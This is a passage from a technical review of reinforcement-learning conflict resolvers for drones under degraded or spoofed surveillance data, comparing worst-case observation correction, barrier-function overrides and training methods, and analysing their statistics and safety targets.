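Voting may not help much, because all five copies start from the same report. If that report puts an intruder 60 metres too far away, the copies scatter around the wrong position, and most of them may favour the wrong action. If each copy independently led to the right action with probability 0.7, the right action would get at least three of the five votes 84% of the time. With a probability of 0.3, it would do so only 16% of the time, so voting would make the wrong action more likely than using a single copy would. Voting can reduce switching between two actions,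 but it cannot recover information missing from the report.

The artificial noise is also very large. If the scaled positions cover 100 nautical miles, noise of a tenth of the range is 10 nautical miles, more than three times the separation minimum in that study. Copies drawn from a tracker's error estimate would at least have a realistic spread.

### The worst traffic picture within the error limit

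In their July 2026 study of drones, Zongo and Wei instead assume that the error has a known maximum size, and prepare for the most dangerous situation within that limit. They use a network trained on exact data. The routes and speed steps of 2.57 metres per second are the same as in the March 2026 study of worst-case training, and each episode has about 65 drones.

The observation $o$ is a mixture of the true state $s$ and a false one $\xi$:

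$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi.$$

Here, the corruption level $R$ scales the error in every observation, so at $R = 0.5$ each observation contains half of the largest possible error. In the March study, $R$ was the probability that an observation was false. The largest position and speed errors are the same as in that study, 60 metres along each axis and 2 metres per second, but headings are always correct. The simulated attacker uses these errors to hide danger by making aircraft appear farther apart and closing more slowly than they are.

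The resolver isn't given $R$, so the designer chooses a limit $R_{\max}$. If the limit is high enough, each drone's true position is within $\delta = 60R_{\max}$ metres of its reported position on each axis.

To compare the possible states, Zongo and Wei use a barrier function, which is positive when two aircraft are safe and negative when they are not:

$$h = |\mathbf{r}|^2 - D^2 + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$

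Here $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the ownship's position and velocity relative to the intruder, and $D$ is the NMAC threshold of 100 metres. The product $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is negative when the aircraft are closing, and the constant $\alpha$, in seconds, sets its weight. For two drones 300 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, $h$ is $50{,}000$ with $\alpha = 5$ and $-40{,}000$ with $\alpha = 20$, so whether the same encounter counts as safe can depend on $\alpha$.

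The worst case is the state with the lowest $h$ within the error limit. Zongo and Wei calculate it by moving the two aircraft towards each other by $\delta$ on each axis:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{own}}^* = \mathbf{p}_{\text{own}} - \delta\,\text{sign}(\mathbf{r}), \qquad \mathbf{p}_{\text{int}}^* = \mathbf{p}_{\text{int}} + \delta\,\text{sign}(\mathbf{r}).$$

They then change each speed by $2R_{\max}$ metres per second in whichever direction makes the aircraft close faster.

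With $R_{\max} = 0.7$, each aircraft moves 42 metres, so the gap on an axis shrinks by 2 × 0.7 × 60 = 84 metres. Suppose the ownship is flying due east, 250 metres behind another drone, and both report 20 metres per second. In the worst case, the gap is 166 metres, and the ownship is flying at 21.4 metres per second and the leader at 18.6, so they are closing at 2.8 metres per second.

### When the gap is smaller than the shift

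The formula goes wrong when the reported gap on an axis is less than 84 metres. If the reported gap is 50 metres, the smallest possible true gap is zero, but the formula moves the aircraft past each other, to 34 metres apart. With a reported gap of 10 metres, it puts them 74 metres apart.

This can easily happen on one axis while the aircraft are well separated on the other. Suppose the leader is 150 metres east of the ownship and 2 metres north. The formula changes these gaps to 66 metres and −82 metres, which gives a distance of 105 metres, just outside the NMAC threshold. The closest position within the limit is 66 metres from the ownship. If the drones were flying north-east, still 150 metres apart, the formula would put them 31 metres apart. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the compass direction of the route.

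If the reported gaps on the two axes are both above zero and add up to less than 84 metres, the "worst case" is actually farther away than the report. This probably does little harm, because such aircraft already appear to be inside the 100-metre threshold. A simple repair would be to stop the shift at zero:

$$r_k^* = \text{sign}(r_k)\,\max(|r_k| - 2\delta,\ 0).$$

Even this gives the smallest distance but not always the lowest $h$. The closing term shrinks with the distance, so when two drones close head-on at 40 metres per second, with $\alpha = 5$, $h$ is lowest when they are 100 metres apart.

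The formula also handles one pair of aircraft at a time. A drone with one intruder ahead and another behind would have to move both forwards and backwards, and Zongo and Wei give no rule for combining the pairs.

### Overriding the network's action

One way to use the worst case is to check the network's action against it. A control barrier function is a barrier function that limits which actions are allowed, in this case by the condition

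$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.2.$$

The value of $h$ may lose at most a fifth each second, so it can approach zero but never cross it. At each step the software

1. runs the network on the reported observation to get an action
2. calculates the worst case and its $h$
3. predicts $h$ one second later for each of the three actions
4. carries out the allowed action closest to the network's choice, or, if none is allowed, the one with the highest predicted $h$.

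In the example of two drones 250 metres apart, the worst case has $h = 15{,}232$ with $\alpha = 5$, so an action is allowed if it keeps $h$ above 12,186.

| Action | Predicted $h$ | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 17,289 | Yes |
| Hold speed | 14,349 | Yes |
| Speed up | 11,489 | No |

If the network proposes to hold speed, the override does not intervene. It would do so only once the worst-case gap had shrunk from 166 metres to about 122.

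In the simulations, the number of NMACs with the override was statistically indistinguishable from that with the network alone, whatever the value of $R_{\max}$. The override changed relatively few of the drones' actions when $R_{\max}$ was 0.7 or below, but nearly all of them when $R_{\max}$ was 1 and the data were fairly good. An allowed action almost always existed, so a lack of options does not explain why the override failed to reduce NMACs.

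### Giving the network the worst case

The alternative is to put the worst-case positions and speeds into the observation, run the network on it, and carry out the network's action unchanged. In the example, the network would receive a gap of 166 metres and a closing speed of 2.8 metres per second, and could slow the aircraft at once.

With $R_{\max} = 0.7$, this reduced the mean number of NMACs over all corruption levels from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. The table gives averages over 100 episodes. Its second column gives the calculated difference between the corrected and true gaps on each axis if the attacker always uses the full error.

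| Intensity $R$ | Error left in the gap | NMACs, reported data | NMACs, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 m too small | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 54 m too small | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 42 m too small | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 24 m too small | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 6 m too large | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 36 m too large | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The second column helps to explain the result. The attacker moves the aircraft apart by $120R$ metres on each axis, and the correction moves them back together by 84 metres. At $R = 0.7$ the two cancel, and the network receives the true positions. The correction did worst at the two ends of the range, where the remaining error is large. With exact data it raised NMACs from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, probably because a drone that brakes for a nonexistent danger ahead gets in the way of the traffic behind.

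The test suits the correction unusually well because every error makes the traffic look safer than it is. Multipath would sometimes make two aircraft appear closer than they are, and the correction would then add to the error. An attacker could cause such errors on purpose. The false observations in the March 2026 study caused far more NMACs in a clean-trained network, about 18 per episode at worst compared with 0.67 in this test. Nobody has published a test of the correction against those observations.

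### Why the two methods differ

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The barrier condition covers only the next second. The network has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and an override partway through can disrupt them. Correcting the observation instead leaves the whole sequence to the network. This fits the example above, in which the override allowed the drone to hold its speed when the network could have started to slow it down.

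They also point to the effect of $\alpha$. Overriding performed worse as $\alpha$ rose, and at 20 seconds it was worse than no protection, while correcting the observation worked about equally well at every value. The first result supports their explanation, since a large $\alpha$ triggers interventions in encounters the network would have resolved. The second was inevitable because the formulas for the worst-case positions and speeds do not contain $\alpha$, so the network received the same correction each time.

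The results also don't rule out control barrier functions in general. Zongo and Wei designed theirs by hand and added it to an already trained network with only three actions. They mention other work in which the barrier function and the policy are trained together, with better results.

The one advantage of overriding is a formal guarantee. If $h$ starts at zero or above and every action meets the condition, $h$ never becomes negative, whatever the network proposes. A regulator that requires proof might prefer this to a correction whose safety depends on the network. But the guarantee holds only if an allowed action exists at every step, the error limit is high enough, and the prediction is right. The prediction keeps the intruder's speed constant, although the intruder's own resolver may be changing it. In the simulations, overriding left about as many NMACs as no protection, so some of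 these conditions evidently failed.

### Delay and the error limit

Zongo and Wei expect the corrected observation to make drones slow down earlier and more often, even when unnecessary, which would lengthen flights and reduce the number of drones a route can carry. They did not measure these effects. As an illustration, a drone flying one speed step below its cruising speed of 20 metres per second would take 574 seconds to cover a 10-kilometre route instead of 500, or 15% longer.

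To set $R_{\max}$, the designer also has to know roughly how bad the data will get. A value of 0.1 made the correction too small, and NMACs stayed high at $R = 0.25$ and above. A value of 1 caused too many false alarms when the data were good. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs, but a delivery flight may pass through both.

A limit that changed during the flight would be better. It could be based on a Kalman filter's error estimate for each aircraft, which would make the correction smaller when reports are good. But this would fail in the cases that matter most, because a steady reflection or a slow spoofing drift leaves the estimate small while the true error grows.

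Wrong headings are another gap, since an attacker who could falsify them might defeat the correction by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. Zongo and Wei expect the correction to work better with a network that has had worst-case training, but they have not tested this.

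## What the simulation tests can and cannot show

Only a few studies have tested learned resolvers with bad surveillance data, and they used different aircraft, errors and comparisons. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, March 2026) tested worst-case training, and Zongo and Wei tested corrected observations in July. The table compares these two drone studies with two earlier ones on airliners.

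| | Guo and colleagues | Badea and colleagues | Zongo and colleagues | Zongo and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airliners | Airliners | Drones | Drones |
| Minimum distance | 3 NM | 5 NM | 100 m | 100 m |
| Largest position error | None | 500 m | 85 m | 85 m |
| Error as share of minimum | 0% | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| Error over time | None | New every 5 s | True or false, chosen anew every 1 s | At every step, always hiding danger |
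| Late reports | No | No, but late commands | No | No |
| Missed reports | No | No | No | No |
| Compared with | Same network without voting | Network trained and tested without errors | Clean-trained network | Same network without correction |
| Episodes per result | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 85-metre error combines errors of 60 metres on each axis. Relative to the minimum distance, the drone errors are about 16 times as large as the airliner errors, so good results for airliners are weak evidence about drones.

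Other studies fill some of the gaps. Vlaskin and colleagues compared learned resolvers with MVP, and Fremond and colleagues included communication loss in training. The New York air taxi study by Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden covered both position noise, at about 7% of its horizontal threshold, and a complete loss of intruder data. Several combinations still appear to be untested with learned resolvers:

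- reports of varying age, with no other error
- a position error that stays the same for a whole encounter, in traffic where every aircraft uses the resolver
- late reports combined with position errors, or missed reports combined with spoofing
- noise training, worst-case training, a tracker and MVP, all given the same errors.

The last gap is the most awkward for a designer, who has to choose among those methods.

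### Small numbers of events

If NMACs happen independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per episode, the chance of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred episodes without a single NMAC therefore leave room for a true rate of 3 per 100 episodes. This applies to the "near-zero collision rates" that Zongo and colleagues report at moderate corruption. (These are NMACs, not collisions.)

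Small counts also make it hard to measure the cost of a safety method when the data are good. With exact data, Zongo and Wei found 0.02 NMACs per episode without their correction and 0.08 with it, which is two events against eight. If the correction made no difference, each of the ten events would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, is

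$$p = 2\times\frac{45+10+1}{2^{10}} = 0.11.$$

The result does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so the increase could be due to chance. It could also be large, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.8 to 39. A test with about 220 episodes per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 0.02 to 0.08.

Even this calculation may overstate the evidence. If the software records an NMAC once for each of the two aircraft involved, the comparison is one encounter against four, and $p$ rises to 0.38. NMACs may also cluster, which would weaken the evidence further.

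The evidence that the correction helps is much stronger. At an intensity of 0.25, it reduced NMACs from 19 to two ($p \approx 0.0002$). The odd drop in NMACs without the correction, from 31 at an intensity of 0.5 to 23 at 0.75, needs no explanation, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about a third of the time.

### Flight hours and target levels of safety

A target level of safety is the accident rate that aviation planners are willing to accept. Kim and colleagues consider targets for air taxis from one fatal accident in ten million hours to one in ten billion, and use one in a billion as their main example.

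Comparing the drone results with such a target requires converting episodes into flight hours. With about 65 drones per episode and 500 seconds per flight, the July study simulated about 9 flight hours per episode, or about 900 hours in 100 episodes. Two NMACs in that time is a rate of about one every 450 flight hours.

Most NMACs are not collisions. Suppose the aircraft are at the same altitude, their miss distances are spread evenly from 100 metres on one side to 100 metres on the other, and they collide if their centres pass within 14.5 metres, the aircraft size that Kim and colleagues use. Then 14.5% of NMACs are collisions. If every collision is fatal and no other system intervenes, a target of $10^{-9}$ accidents per hour allows

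$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.145} = 6.9\times10^{-9}\ \text{NMACs per flight hour}.$$

Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take $3/(6.9\times10^{-9})$, or about 430 million flight hours without an NMAC. That is 48 million episodes, nearly half a million times as many as in the July study.

This is a lot of computing, but it is feasible. If an episode took ten seconds to simulate, a thousand processors would finish in less than six days. The harder problem is that the result would hold only for the kinds of surveillance error the simulator models.

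Breaking an accident into stages can reduce the amount of simulation. Kim and colleagues calculate the probability of a collision as

$$P(\text{C}) = P(\text{V})\times P(\text{D}\mid\text{V})\times P(\text{C}\mid\text{D},\text{V}),$$

where V is a separation violation, D a failure to detect it, and C a collision. If each of three such probabilities were one in a thousand, their product would be one in a billion, and 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to test each one. With a learned resolver, the calculation would also have to include detected conflicts that the resolver fails to resolve, which Kim and colleagues leave out.

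Failures at different stages may share a cause, however. Kim and colleagues treat the navigation and detection systems as independent but acknowledge that they may be correlated. If a reflected satellite signal gives a drone the wrong position, that error can cause the violation and also hide it from the detector. Testing the stages separately would be misleading unless each test started with the wrong position that caused the previous failure.

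Their calculation also shows why tests with ordinary noise are not enough for a demanding safety target. With a containment radius of 75 metres, ordinary position errors determine the required separation only for targets up to about one accident in 50 million hours. For stricter targets, complete ADS-B failures determine it, and further improvements in ordinary accuracy do not reduce it. Similarly, at a target of one accident in a billion hours, a learned resolver's safety would probably depend mostly on conditions too rare to appear in a typical set of test episodes.

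### Why two drone studies report 18 and 0.67 NMACs

Zongo and colleagues report about 18 NMACs per episode for networks trained on clean data and tested on almost fully corrupted data, while Zongo and Wei report 0.67. The first figure is about 27 times the second, although both studies used similar routes, the same speed steps and the same limit on position errors.

The corruption level $R$ is a probability in the March study and an intensity in the July study. At $R = 0.5$, a drone in the March study receives an error of 60 metres per axis half the time, while a drone in the July study receives an error of 30 metres per axis all the time. The average error is the same, but the root-mean-square error is 42 metres in the March study and 30 metres in the July study.

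This does not explain the gap between 18 and 0.67, because the two definitions are almost the same near $R = 1$, where drones in both studies receive nearly the full error at nearly every step. The attacks still differ in their choice of false data. The March attack minimises the critic's estimate and can falsify headings, while the July attack only hides danger.

Drones in the March study enter each route at least 30 seconds apart, which is 600 metres at cruising speed, and the July study follows the same setup. A drone that fails to react to hidden danger ahead therefore often still has room. The March attack may do more harm than hiding danger because it provokes needless speed changes, which use up that room. Running both attacks on the same network would test this explanation.

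The two safety methods can't yet be ranked by their results. Worst-case training reduced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from about 18 to 5, or by 72%, and correcting the observations reduced them from 0.67 to 0.08, or by 88%. The correction had the larger percentage reduction, but it was tested against a much less harmful attack that suited it.

### Whether robustness carries over

Most of these studies test only one or two kinds of error, so it matters whether a network that tolerates one kind will tolerate another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this on a much larger scale in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They tested groups of learned controllers that operated robot hands, quadrotor swarms, road traffic and power grids, but not air traffic.

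They trained networks with 34 different settings on 18 tasks, using five random seeds for each, and tested them under 27 conditions. That makes 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 hours of GPU time. The conditions included 13 kinds of disturbance:

- six to observations, namely random noise, a gradient-based attack and a learned attack, each applied weakly to all agents or more strongly to one
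- six to actions, arranged in the same way
- one to the environment, such as a change in mass.

Li and colleagues then calculated how closely the results under each disturbance matched those under every other. Results matched significantly less closely between the observation, action and environment categories than within each one. They also matched less closely between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of uncertainty does not carry over to another.

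The statistical evidence may be weaker than it looks. Thirteen disturbances form 78 different pairs, but the degrees of freedom in the first test imply 156 values, so each pair may have been counted twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between categories would probably remain significant, but the difference between one agent and all agents probably would not.

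The networks in this comparison had also trained without disturbances, so the experiment measures the robustness networks have without being trained for it. It does not directly show how a network trained to withstand one type of error would handle another. On that question, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained to withstand disturbed actions remained vulnerable to disturbed observations.

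This is a reason not to rely on training with disturbed commands to protect aircraft against false positions. There is more support in the benchmark for training on worst-case position errors and then flying with random position noise, since both are observation errors and results within that category matched more closely. The benchmark provides no evidence on late or missed reports, because none of its 13 disturbances involves them.

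Li and colleagues also measured resilience separately from robustness, by starting a new run from the situation a disturbance had left behind, with no further errors. The equivalent in air traffic would be two drones that are 120 metres apart and closing when their satellite reception returns. A network might perform well under steady noise and still handle this badly, because such situations were rare in its training. NMAC counts for whole episodes cannot separate robustness from resilience.

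Li and colleagues improved robustness by 35% on average by changing only ordinary training settings. For example, they stopped training at the best point and let the critic learn faster than the policy. A new training method could therefore beat its baseline partly because its designers tuned it more carefully. Better tuning could easily explain a small difference between two resolvers, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 18 NMACs to 5.

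### Input quality and operating limits

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of machine-learning systems to define an operational design domain, which is the range of conditions the system is meant to work in, and to set quality requirements for its data. For a learned resolver, surveillance errors would have to be part of both. Judging by its tests, the robust network of March 2026 would have roughly these limits:

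- position errors of up to 60 metres per axis
- speed errors of up to 2 metres per second and heading errors of up to 5 degrees
- false observations no more than about a third of the time, at random moments
- reports from all aircraft arriving together and without delay
- no more than five intruders within 500 metres.

Existing surveillance rules do not guarantee such conditions. Kim and colleagues list the codes an aircraft uses to report its containment radius. The US rule for ADS-B requires at least code 7, for a radius below 370 metres, so the error in a compliant position can far exceed the 60-metre limit. Code 9, for a radius below 75 metres, is also not quite enough, because the whole error could lie along one axis. Enforcing the limit with these codes would require code 10, for a radius below 25 metres, which many receivers could not achieve between tall buildings.

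The rule also limits how often equipment faults may cause an aircraft to transmit false or misleading information. Kim and colleagues take the limit to be a probability of one in 100,000. At that limit, a target of one fatal accident in a billion hours would allow no more than one such fault in 10,000 to end in a fatal accident.

If a fault lasts an hour and does as much harm as the strongest errors in the July study, about one fault in 90 would cause a collision without the correction, and one in 780 with it. These estimates use 9 flight hours per episode and 14.5% of NMACs ending in a collision. The rate with the correction is still about 13 times too high unless another safety system prevents most of the remaining collisions.

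Operating limits are useful only if the aircraft can detect when it has crossed them. Software can easily check a report's age and the number of intruders, but it can't measure position error directly, and the quality codes may not reveal spoofing. Drones would also tend to cross the limits together, since jamming or poor satellite reception affects a whole area. Any backup procedure would have to work for all of them at once, without accurate position data for any of them.
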